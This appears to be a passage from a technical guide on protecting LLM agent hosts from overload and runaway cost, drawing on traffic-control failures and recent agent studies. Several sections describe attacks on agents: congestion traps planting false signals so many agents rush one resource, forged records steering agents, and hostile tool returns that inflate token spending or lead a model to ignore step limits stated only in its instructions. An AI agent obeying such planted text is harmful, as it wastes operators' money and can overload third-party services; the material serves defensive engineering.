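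The agents crowded onto the same server even when both servers worked normally. Groups running on GPT-6 Luna saw accurate counts of the requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected all drew the same conclusion from the counts and moved to B, which had been idle. The eight that B rejected then all went back to A. Without these counts, rejected agents mostly retried A, and the jobs finished sooner.

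In the main tests, service A failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Agents on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 that had used only service B and were not told that recovery was possible never tried A in 1,152 decisions. In a final round with nine jobs left, the researchers gave every agent a record of one successful request at A. Sending at least six jobs to A and at least two to B would have completed eight of the nine.

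| Model | Jobs completed, out of a possible eight |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 |

The first four models sent nearly every job to A, which completed six and rejected the rest while B stood idle. Gemini used both servers but sent too many jobs to the smaller one. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of 74%, the average would have been 7.40.

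The underuse in this study and the overload in Mori and Johnson's are therefore closely related. When nine agents use server A, they overload it and leave server B unused. Each study's design determines which effect appears in its results.

| | Mori and Johnson | Ezaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 or 4 | 16, with 9 left in the final-round tests |
| Choice | Use one resource or stay away | Use server A, use server B or wait |
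| If too many choose the same thing | Everyone who chose it loses a point | The server fills its places by lottery and rejects the rest |
| Length | 30 to 100 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Main measure | How often demand exceeded capacity | How many jobs the group completed |
| What differed between groups | Several things at once | Usually one thing at a time |

Ezaki and colleagues' results are better evidence about cause because their groups started from identical situations. The results are also closer to the travel agent's choice between two suppliers. They don't support a general rule that more capable models crowd more. Sol and Opus used more reasoning than Luna and Haiku but completed about the same number of jobs.

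Giving the agents different inputs helped some models. When each agent's prompt included a different, unexplained number, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. The numbers had no effect on Haiku and little effect on Luna. Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing made no difference either.

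Explicit rules worked when the model followed them. The researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and the others to use A. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, but Luna did not do reliably better. If the travel company has two hotel suppliers, its host could make the same random split in ordinary code, without relying on the model to follow the rule.

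Crowding also did no harm when there was enough room or time. Luna and Haiku lost nothing by sending everything to A when there were six jobs left instead of nine, or two rounds instead of one. Spare capacity at the popular service can therefore make up for agents all making the same choice.

### Congestion traps

An attacker might cause such crowding on purpose. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, calls this a congestion trap and defines it as broadcasting a signal that makes many similar agents demand the same limited resource at once. Its examples are an uncongested road and a cheap, high-quality stock.

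For AI travel agents, the signal might be a false notice of cheap rooms at one Lisbon hotel. If 10,000 agents each searched that hotel twice within a minute, its server would receive about 333 requests a second. If the server failed and three layers of retries multiplied every search, the rate could rise to 9,000 requests a second. Each agent would at first make a normal number of calls for a real customer, so limiting individual runs would do little to prevent the initial rush. The hotel would also have no obvious attacker to block.

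The hotel's response could send the crowd of agents elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a seller that raises its price when agents rush in. The agents then all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a congestion trap. Franklin and colleagues place it among the systemic traps, part of what they call "a more theoretical attack surface". However, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. A demonstration would need an attacker to plant a signal that causes a group of agents to overload something.

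Agents can congest a shared resource without an attacker. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared forecast led agents to choose the same road, and they kept doing so even after experiencing the congestion. Groups of only people split almost evenly between the roads. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the one the agents avoided, which lowered the total cost but divided it unequally.

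In Ezaki and colleagues' test, a single record of a successful request drew every Sol agent to the same server. The record was true, but the agents could check it only by sending a request, so a forged one would probably have worked just as well.

Agents outside a laboratory may not be similar enough for this to work. Gemini responded to the same record by favouring the other server, so a mixture of models might spread the load by accident. The experiments also used simulated roads and servers rather than measuring traffic on real websites or programming interfaces, and all the agents chose at once. Real customers make their requests at different times. If the same 10,000 agents searched the Lisbon hotel over a whole day instead of a minute, its server would receive about one request every four seconds.

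## Lessons from air, road and network traffic control

Air traffic control, traffic signals and the internet also direct other people's traffic through limited space. Their failures are better documented than most agent failures, and an operator can copy several of the remedies in ordinary host code.

### A valid flight plan that stopped the system

On 28 August 2023, one plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the UK's automatic processing of flight plans for almost six hours, even though the plan complied with all the international rules.

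Airlines file plans for European airspace with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts each plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to the countries concerned. In the UK it goes to NATS, the company that controls traffic between airports. NATS's software extracts the UK part of the route for the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened when the plan arrived at 08:32:

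1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit point.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK.
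4. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that controllers wouldn't receive false data.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

All this took less than 20 seconds, according to NATS's final report. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it from a hardware fault. But it ran the same software as the main system, so the same input stopped both.

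Restarting didn't help, because a separate message system kept the plan at the front of its queue until the software confirmed processing it, which never happened. Each time the two systems reconnected, the message system sent the plan again and the software stopped again. The message system couldn't set a message aside after repeated failures. NATS's engineers called the manufacturer more than four hours after the first failure. The manufacturer estimates that within 30 minutes it found the solution, which was to move the plan to a different queue.

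More than 700,000 passengers were affected. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS (2023) argued at the time that the system could not reject the flight plan without understanding the consequences, or let it through without the risk of misleading controllers. The software had processed more than 15 million plans in five years, and the fault occurred only when six unusual conditions coincided. There were no safety incidents that day. The review panel accepted that safety came first, but concluded that the system should have been designed to quarantine the plan.

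Later evidence supports the panel. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 software would have passed this plan to staff and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021.

The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about how airlines and airports treat stranded passengers. It told NATS to review its software testing, emergency arrangements and policy on when backups should run different software. It also recommended earlier warnings to airlines, engineering cover that matches demand, and regular rehearsals across the industry.

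An agent's host can fail in the same way. Suppose the travel agent's host saves unfinished runs and resumes them after a restart. If a malformed hotel result crashes it, the host will restart, resume the same booking and crash again, and no other customer can book. To prevent this, the host can save a count of failed attempts for each run and set a run aside for an employee after its second failure. That booking then fails closed (it stops on error) while the service keeps running. A second copy of the host would not help, for the same reason that NATS's backup didn't.

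### How NATS limited the traffic

With the software down, staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 800 the software handled in a typical busy hour. NATS had four hours of flight data stored, but it went out of date as flights changed.

NATS therefore used admission control, which means refusing or queueing new work when there is no capacity for it. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, to match the number staff could enter. It couldn't hold back aircraft already flying, so staff prioritised updating those flights over entering new ones.

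The travel company should do the same when its model provider slows down. A customer who hasn't started can wait or come back later, but one whose booking stops halfway may have paid for a flight but have no hotel room. The host should stop accepting new bookings first and use the remaining capacity to finish the open ones.

### False reports from one vehicle

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined a traffic-signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Equipped cars broadcast their position and speed, and the system uses them to set the order and length of the green lights. In tests at real junctions, the system had cut total delay by 26.6%.

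Each message carries a digital signature that proves which car sent it. The researchers assumed that the signatures worked and that the attacker had one car, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station. The car used its real identity and a valid signature but reported a false position and speed.

One attack reported a car that would arrive very late. By default, the system planned only two stages of lights ahead, so each direction got one green light in the plan, and the planner tried to fit in every car in its data. It therefore kept the light green for a car that didn't exist while real ones waited elsewhere. In snapshots of simulated traffic, the most damaging false report raised total delay by 68.1% on average. That made total delay 23.4% higher than it would have been without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

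Planning five stages ahead reduced the increase to 11.5%, because the planner could make the late car wait for a later green light. The developers had chosen two stages because the roadside computers were too slow to plan further ahead.

The other attack targeted the transition period, when many cars would still lack the equipment. The system has to estimate where those cars are, and it assumes that a stopped car far back in a lane has a queue in front of it. A single false report of a car stopped at the far end of a lane therefore makes the system estimate a full lane of cars that aren't there. The table shows how much total delay increased when the researchers attacked continuously for an hour, using the attack best suited to each setting.

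| Cars with the equipment | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning in five stages nearly defeated the attack when every car had the equipment, but it made things much worse when only some did, because the planner could postpone the same real cars again and again. Queues for left turns then overflowed and blocked the lanes going straight on. During one such jam, 22% of cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. All these results come from simulations, though the hour-long tests used the map of a real junction and traffic counts from an hour of video.

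The signatures didn't help because they prove who sent a message, not whether it is true. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the reports against sensors that the attacker can't control, such as the detectors already under the road at many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed this idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, combining roadside sensors with patterns that real traffic should follow.

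A hotel supplier with a valid login can likewise falsely report that it has no rooms or demand another verification step. The host can check the answer against a second supplier's, or check whether the number of calls is unusual for that supplier. It can also limit how long one participant holds up the rest. If the agent waits for all five suppliers it is comparing, one slow supplier delays every booking. If the host sets a deadline for each supplier, it can answer using the other four.

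### How networks slow down

The internet carries data in small pieces called packets. When packets reach a router faster than it can forward them, the router queues them and discards any that don't fit. A sender that gets no confirmation sends the packet again. During an overload, these copies add to the traffic that caused the losses, until the link is busy but delivers very little new data. Engineers call this congestion collapse, and retry storms among agents follow the same pattern. In October 1986, it cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

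The remedy was to make senders slow down when they lose packets. Under the standard method, a sender gradually increases the number of packets it has in transit until it loses one, then halves that number. Halving relieves the link quickly, and the gradual increase tests whether the link can carry more.

The method also divides capacity fairly without a central authority. Suppose one sender has 12 packets in transit and another has 4. After a loss they halve to 6 and 2, then grow by the same amount to 10 and 6, then halve again to 5 and 3. Each halving also halves the gap between them, from 8 to 4 to 2. But this works only if every sender cooperates, because one that ignores losses takes the capacity that the others give up.

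Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, four and eight. It needs randomness, or clients that failed together will retry together. Suppose 100 agents fail at the same moment and are due to wait eight seconds. If each adds a random delay of up to one second, they all return within the same second. If each instead picks a random wait between zero and eight seconds, only about 12 return per second. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small models, uses this wider spread, which engineers call full jitter. It retries only after rate-limit errors and temporary faults, never after a refusal or an invalid request.

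A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. After too many errors it "opens", and calls fail immediately without reaching the service. After a pause it lets one call through as a test. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise the pause starts again. Unlike backoff, which spaces out one client's attempts, a shared circuit breaker stops calls from all the clients behind it, including those that haven't yet had an error.

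### What happens without a hop limit

Sometimes two routers each list the other as the next step towards a destination, and they pass a packet back and forth. Internet packets carry a hop limit for this reason. Each router lowers the limit by one and discards the packet when the limit reaches zero, so nobody has to detect the loop or understand its cause to stop the packet.

Ethernet, the usual technology for wired office networks, has no such number in its messages. A switch copies a broadcast message to every cable except the one it arrived on. If someone accidentally connects the switches in a loop, the copies go round indefinitely, and with several loops they also multiply. This broadcast storm can fill the network within seconds and continue until someone breaks the loop. Network engineers usually prevent it by configuring the switches to coordinate and turn off some links so that no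 loop remains.

In the CORBA tests, agents repeated a blocking message to one another, much like a broadcast storm. Most agent frameworks limit the steps in one agent's loop. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps for three types of agent, and 25 steps is the default in the LangGraph framework. But if the count restarts when one agent hands the task to another, two agents could delegate to each other indefinitely while each stays within its own limit. To prevent this, the hosts must pass the remaining count along with the task, as routers do with a packet's hop limit.

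| Control | In air, road or network traffic | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Move one bad flight plan out of the queue | Set aside a run that has crashed the host twice |
| A different backup | Run different software on the second machine | Keep a simpler fallback, such as a search form without a model |
| Independent check | Compare a car's report with road sensors | Compare a tool's answer with another source |
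| Admission control | Limit departures to what staff can handle | Queue new runs and finish the open ones |
| Slowing down on loss | Halve the packets in transit | Halve the number of simultaneous model calls after an error |
| Backoff with randomness | Wait longer and at random before resending | Do the same for model and tool calls |
| Circuit breaker | Stop sending to a failing service, then test it | Remove a failing tool for all runs, then test it with one call |
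| Hop limit | Discard a packet after a set number of routers | Stop a task after a set number of steps, counted across all agents |

### HiveMind and other schedulers for agents

On 15 April 2026, a group of researchers ran 11 Claude Code agents at once on one Anthropic account. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

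*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between a group of agents and the model provider. It limits how many requests are open at once, and pauses when the provider reports that little of the rate limit remains. It raises its limit on open requests by half a request at a time while replies are fast, and halves it when they become slow or fail. After one error, a limit of eight falls to four and needs eight increases to recover. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, a circuit breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds and then tries one. The program also gives each agent a token budget and puts urgent tasks first. It retries requests that fail because of temporary errors, so the agent gets a delayed reply instead of an error.

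The main tests used simulated agents and a simulated provider.

| Test | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Heavier load | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Heavier load | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Heavier load | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Re-creation of the April incident | 11 | 73% | 18% |
| Low rate limit and random errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden delays | 10 | 100% | 0% |

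The first column of failures probably overstates the problem. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, and 8 of the 11 failed in the re-creation, compared with 3 of the 11 real agents. Another test ran ten agents on each of two real model servers on a local machine, but those servers queue requests themselves, and every agent finished with or without HiveMind. That test shows only that HiveMind adds less than three milliseconds per request.

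Agyemang and colleagues then switched off one control at a time in the 11-agent test. Seven agents failed without retries, and one failed without the slowing-down rule. None failed when either the limit on open requests or the tracking of rate limits was switched off. With only the limit on open requests running, nine failed. The complete system had no failures in this test but two in the main one, so a difference of one or two agents means little, but the effect of retries is large enough to trust. HiveMind sends all retries through one queue, which avoids the waves that occur when agents retry separately. An operator who installs such a program should turn off retries in the other layers, or the attempts will multiply.

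The researchers didn't measure the separate effects of the token budgets or the priorities, and none of the agents was hostile. A queue also can't add capacity. At 50 requests a minute, one of the limits tested, the travel agent could handle only about six of the 120 bookings it receives each minute.

Tests on real models give better evidence that slowing down works. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied large batches of agents that share GPUs. While an agent waits for a tool, the server may delete its intermediate results from the key-value cache to make room for other agents, and must then recalculate them when the agent resumes. In one run on DeepSeek-V3, this recalculation took 49.1% of the total time. Adding agents at that stage reduced the work completed, much as extra packets do in a congestion collapse.

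One controller for batches of AI agents admits more agents while the cache works well and cuts the number sharply when it doesn't. It pauses whole agents instead of individual requests, so those already admitted can keep their stored results. In the best cases, the batches ran about four times as fast on Qwen3-32B and nearly twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3. A fixed limit would work less well because each agent's history grows as it runs, so agents that fit in memory at the start can overfill it later. These were batch jobs, so nobody was waiting on a paused agent, but a travel customer would notice the pause.

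### Where the analogy fails

Counting packets is a fair measure of network load because packet size is limited, usually to about 1,500 bytes on Ethernet. Agent runs vary far more in size. The travel agent reads 42 times as many tokens in its runaway booking as in an ordinary one, and Agyemang and colleagues put a single coding session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. A host that admits 60 runs can't predict from that count how much work they will need.

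A router reads the address and hop limit at the start of a packet and ignores the contents, so nothing written in the contents can raise the limit. A model doesn't separate instructions from content this way, so if the step limit is only a sentence in the standing instructions, a hostile tool return may lead the model to ignore it. The step count therefore has to stay in the host, where text can't change it. Even then, hostile text can influence how the model uses its remaining steps.

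An agent chooses each step after reading the previous result, whereas routers determine a packet's path. The agent's whole route can't be checked in advance, unlike the route an airline files before take-off. An agent can also respond to a control in unexpected ways. If a circuit breaker removes the main hotel search, the model may use the similarly named "hotels_search", which has a much smaller inventory. When the host removes a tool, it should also decide which tools may replace it.

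Repeating an action can do harm, too. An internet receiver recognises a duplicate packet and discards it, but a payment service may charge the customer twice if the first call succeeded and only the reply was lost. Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unneeded key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The host can avoid the problem by storing the key and attaching it to every retry.

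If a service doesn't accept such keys, the host can check whether the action took effect before trying again, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes. This check can miss a completed payment that hasn't yet appeared in the service's records.

Waiting and retrying also works only if the fault is temporary. Iannillo and colleagues classified 13,824 faults reported in public MCP projects. They rated 91.3% as permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone fixes them, and only 0.75% as brief faults that clear by themselves. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so the true share of brief faults is probably higher. Still, a host that retries every error will often spend money on calls that can't succeed.

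Network controls also depend on a visible sign of trouble, such as a lost packet or an error code. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that retries and circuit breakers can't distinguish a timeout from a wrong choice of tool, a malformed input or outdated context. If a confusion attack sends the agent to the wrong hotel service, that service returns a quick, valid reply, so a circuit breaker records no failure.

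## Setting limits on calls, tokens, time and money

Some agent software doesn't limit runs by default, including Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and the software that Docker's *Budget* covers. The developer has to decide what to count, where to enforce the limit, how high to set it, and what happens when a run reaches it.

### What to count

Model calls are the easiest to count, but limiting them restricts cost only loosely. Suppose the travel agent's host stops every run after 14 calls. With 1,000-token returns, the model reads 147,000 tokens over the run, which costs 29 cents without caching. If the first return is instead a 125,000-token PDF, the model reads about 1.76 million tokens and the cost rises to $3.52.

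*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured this gap by running a retry loop against a dollar cap of about half a cent. The step limits in three agent frameworks let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5. That is only 7.5 cents, but spending controlled only by a step limit could exceed a larger budget by the same ratio.

The number of tokens tracks cost more closely than the number of calls does. Output needs its own limit, because on Sonnet 5.5 it costs five times as much per token as input. Caching also makes token counts a less reliable measure of cost, since 144,000 input tokens could cost the travel company 29 cents without caching and 9 cents with it.

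A money limit combines the limits on calls, tokens and time, but it counts only what the software can price. Docker's limit counts a model without a listed price, such as one on the company's own machines, as zero, although it warns the user. According to *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), the spending cap on Anthropic's hosted agents counts model tokens at list price. The cap excludes fees for searches and other tools.

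None of these limits stops a run that spends 20 minutes waiting for a slow tool. When 5% of the travel agent's requests waited that long, the average number of open runs rose from 60 to 177. If the host ended every run after two minutes, the average would be 69.

For the travel agent, it is sensible to limit input tokens, reply length, the size of each tool return and the duration of the whole run. Retries should count towards the same limits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends setting one stated limit on the time and attempts that a failure can use, with no layer repeating another layer's retries.

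### Where to enforce the limit

The limit belongs in the host's code, where text from a tool can't change it. Asking the model to monitor its own usage would work poorly even without an attacker. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict their token use on coding tasks. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model tended to underestimate.

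Operators can't rely on tool servers to set these limits either. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, whose study of denial of wallet supplied the cost formula, read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP servers and connection packages. They found a working limit on size, rate, steps or spending in 17, and only one of those limited spending. The audit didn't cover hosts or settings outside the code. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python kit, who replied that the host application should limit what goes back into the model's context.

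The host can check the limit before or after each call. After nine calls that each return 3,000 tokens, the travel agent has read 144,000 tokens. If the cap is 150,000 and the host counts only past use, it sends a tenth call, and the agent reads another 31,000 tokens, for a total of 175,000. Both Docker's software and Anthropic's hosted agents allow this kind of overshoot. In Avilla's demonstration, a session with a 10-cent cap stopped at 12 cents.

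To prevent the overshoot, the host can reserve the next call's maximum cost. It counts the input, adds the maximum reply length, and refuses the call if the total doesn't fit in the remaining budget. After the call, it returns the unused part. In Khan's main comparison, this method never exceeded the cap in 30 runs, while all five alternatives exceeded it every time.

Reservations tie up money that the run may not need. Khan's default method estimated tokens from the length of the text and reserved about six times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Having the provider count the tokens reduced the excess to almost nothing but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Khan also warns that some providers charge for hidden reasoning beyond the maximum reply length, so a reservation based on that length can be too small.

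Several agents sharing one budget can overspend it even if each checks the balance first. Suppose 10 cents remain and two agents each start a call that costs 8. If both read the balance before either subtracts the cost of its call, both calls go ahead and the total is 16 cents. In Khan's test of this error, the group overspent in all 30 runs, but never when a lock made the agents check and subtract one at a time. Giving each agent its own full allowance would also defeat the cap, because the total would grow with the number of agents. Docker therefore makes all the sub-agents in a session draw on the same budget.

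Sometimes a call breaks off and the host can't tell how much it used. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes counting the full amount reserved for the call as used unless a better measurement is available. This may overcount the run's usage, but it stops an attacker from getting uncounted calls by breaking connections.

### How high to set it

Suppose the travel company caps each run at 150,000 input tokens and checks the total before every call. An ordinary booking uses 60,000. If an attack makes each call return 3,000 tokens, the agent gets nine calls instead of forty, and the cost without caching falls from $5.00 to $0.29.

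The cap also stops some genuine customers. Someone who wants to compare several dates and hotels may need many searches, each returning a normal 1,000 tokens. If a booking takes 14 calls, the agent reads 147,000 tokens and finishes. If it takes 15, the agent would need to read 165,000, so the host cuts it off.

The company can use logs of ordinary bookings to estimate how often this would happen. In an illustrative log, 2% of bookings take more than 11 calls, 0.4% more than 14, 0.05% more than 19, and none more than 28. The table applies these shares to the company's 172,800 bookings a day. Its last column gives the cost if hostile returns of 3,000 tokens reached 5% of runs, without caching.

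| Cap on input tokens | Calls allowed, 1,000-token returns | Calls allowed, 3,000-token returns | Ordinary bookings cut off per day | Cost of attacked runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 | 7 | 3,456 | $1,570 |
| 150,000 | 14 | 9 | 691 | $2,490 |
| 250,000 | 19 | 12 | 86 | $4,250 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 17 | 0 | $8,230 |
| None | No limit | 40 in this attack | 0 | $43,200 |

Raising the cap from 150,000 to 250,000 would cost about $1,760 more on a day with an attack and save about 605 bookings on a day without one. If the company earns $10 from each booking, the higher cap is better even if attacks are frequent. Raising it further to 500,000 would cost nearly $4,000 more on a day with an attack and save only 86 bookings on a day without one, so it makes sense only if attacks are rare.

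The logs must cover enough runs to include unusual ones, because use varies widely even for one task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 coding problems, four times each. For the same model and problem, the largest run used on average about twice as many tokens as the smallest. But some runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30, so average use is a poor basis for a cap.

The same data suggest that cutting off the most expensive runs would lose fewer correct solutions than their cost implies. Accuracy usually peaked at a moderate cost, and the most expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them solved. These were coding tasks, so limits for a booking agent would have to be based on separate measurements.

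Besides setting a fixed cap, a host can forecast token use. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many more tokens an agent will use and updates the forecast as each call finishes, without asking a model for the estimate. A host could use such a forecast to warn an employee early. But hostile returns also affect the forecast, so the host shouldn't raise the cap just because the forecast has risen.

### When a cap costs the customer the booking

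Some attacks deliver the genuine result after many unnecessary steps. Without a cap, the customer gets the booking and the company pays $5.00. A cap of nine calls reduces the cost to 29 cents, but the customer may get nothing. If 5% of runs were attacked this way, the cap would save the company about $40,700 a day, but up to 8,640 customers a day would lose their bookings. An attacker who wants to drive customers away might prefer that outcome.

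Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off without any attack. They gave 24 legitimate ten-step tasks to Mistral Small 4 and stopped a run when its cost passed 10 cents. The model completed 13 tasks. The cap stopped nine others, all after the ninth step, so the company would have paid for almost all the work on them and received no result.

They also tried a cap that rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the host confirmed progress. With this cap, the model completed 22 of the 24 tasks, at an average cost of 11.3 cents instead of 9.9. This doesn't prove that checking progress helped, because the second cap was also higher, and a fixed cap of 16 cents might have done as well.

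The damage depends on where in the task the run stops. Suppose the travel agent searches 13 times and uses its fourteenth call to pay for the flight. The 150,000-token cap then blocks the fifteenth call, which would have paid for the room, so the customer has a flight to Lisbon but nowhere to stay. To avoid this, the host can check the remaining budget before the first payment. The agent needs three more calls after that payment, to pay for the room, send the e-mail and write the answer. With 1,000-token returns, all three fit if the agent has made no more than ten searches. If it has made more, the host should ask the customer or an employee before it pays for anything.

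### What happens when a run reaches the limit

When an agent reaches a limit, the simplest response is to end the run with an error, but this can throw away useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that an agent had apparently done part of its task, but that the last tool result could not be retrieved after the error. Trying one more step produced the same error.

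Anthropic's hosted agents instead pause and keep the conversation and files. In Avilla's example, an agent doing market research had made 11 tool calls and written nothing when it reached its 10-cent cap. After Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent continued from the same point and finished at a total cost of $1.83. That was 18 times the original budget, which shows how far off a guess can be.

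Someone has to decide whether to raise the cap, and at night nobody may be available. If ordinary code raises it automatically, the run is actually limited by the second, higher cap. Docker's software is stricter and ends the run without an option to continue. It reports the exact limit and the amount used, so an operator at least knows which setting to change.

The travel agent's host could combine these methods by saving the run, keeping enough budget for one last model call without tools, and using that call to tell the customer what the agent has and hasn't booked. An employee could then resume the run or close it. Some bookings would still fail, but the customer would know to look elsewhere.

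A cap on each run also makes larger budgets last longer. With the 150,000-token cap and caching, a developer's $100 a month would cover about 1,070 attacked runs instead of 128. Enough attacks would still use up the budget, so the developer still needs limits per user and an early warning on the monthly total.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old returns

The host can also reduce what each call reads, because many tool returns stop being useful after the model has read them once.

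Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for the host to handle earlier tool returns: keeping them in full, replacing them with a short note of where they came from, or replacing them with a summary of their facts. The latest return always stayed complete. Ordinary code wrote the summaries by fixed rules, so they needed no extra model call. The researchers ran 12 tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting them and taking a majority vote over three tool calls, on GPT-OSS-120B through Groq and on Mistral Small 4 through Mistral.

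Each task had two versions. In one, later returns repeated the facts from earlier ones, so the model didn't need the old text. In that version, keeping all the text on Groq cost 22% more than deleting the old text and 21% more than compressing it. On Mistral, it cost 36% and 30% more, respectively. These figures include caching discounts.

In the other version, each return held a different fact that the model needed at the end. With compression, the model completed 11 of 12 tasks on Groq and 10 of 12 on Mistral, about the same as when the host kept everything. With deletion, it completed only 2 of 12 on each. Deleting old returns would cause a similar problem for the travel agent, which needs the flight times to choose a hotel.

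The savings in this test were only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the runs were so short. Longer runs would save more. If the travel agent's host compressed each 3,000-token return to 300 tokens after the model had read it, the forty-call attack would use about 500,000 input tokens instead of 2.5 million. This would cut the cost from $5.00 to $1.00 without caching, but only from 78 cents to about 40 cents with caching, because cached text is already cheap to reread.

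Compression by fixed rules works well when the important facts are known in advance, such as a price, a date and a booking number. Hotel reviews have no such fields, so a rule could easily drop the sentence the customer cares about. Compression also doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes, so the host still has to cap them.

### Four controls and 41 recorded attacks

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits in the host, which checks them before it sends anything back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions, and the table gives the moderate one.

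| Control | Stops the run when |
|---|---|
| Size | Input passes 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in the session |
| Growth | Input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the first call's input |
| Steps | The agent exceeds 5 tool turns in a row, 3 tool calls in one turn or 15 in total |
| Money | The session's cost passes $0.10 |

The researchers applied these rules to 41 recorded attacks that had run for several turns. Without running a model, a program went through the recorded token counts and noted when a limit would have stopped each attack. All three versions would have stopped every attack. The growth rule mattered most. Without it, the controls would have stopped most types of attack at the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second or third.

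The replay is good evidence that the rules catch these attacks early enough to save money. It can't show how an attacker would respond to the rules, because the recordings were already finished. It also doesn't show whether a customer would have received an answer, since the program only had to stop the run.

Further tests partly fill these gaps. The researchers constructed seven sequences of token counts, most designed to avoid triggering particular limits, for example by growing slowly. The moderate version stopped all seven, at a cost of no more than 10.5 cents each. In live tests, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's size limit stopped the other two. In a separate live set-up, the controls blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish, but those tasks had only four steps.

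Longer tasks did much worse. The moderate step limit interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. It would also stop the travel agent's ordinary booking, which uses seven tool calls in a row. The researchers then changed the rule so that extra steps counted against a run only if its input was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, though the 10-cent limit still stopped seven. The researchers designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows, so this result probably overstates how well the rule works.

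A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens is simpler than the growth rule and worked nearly as well. It also stopped all six types of attack, with no false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs of up to eight turns. It acted later and let through 26% of the attack on average, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth rule. The original growth rule had two false alarms. An operator with little time could reasonably start with a fixed ceiling and add a growth rule later.

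### Budgets for each part of a task

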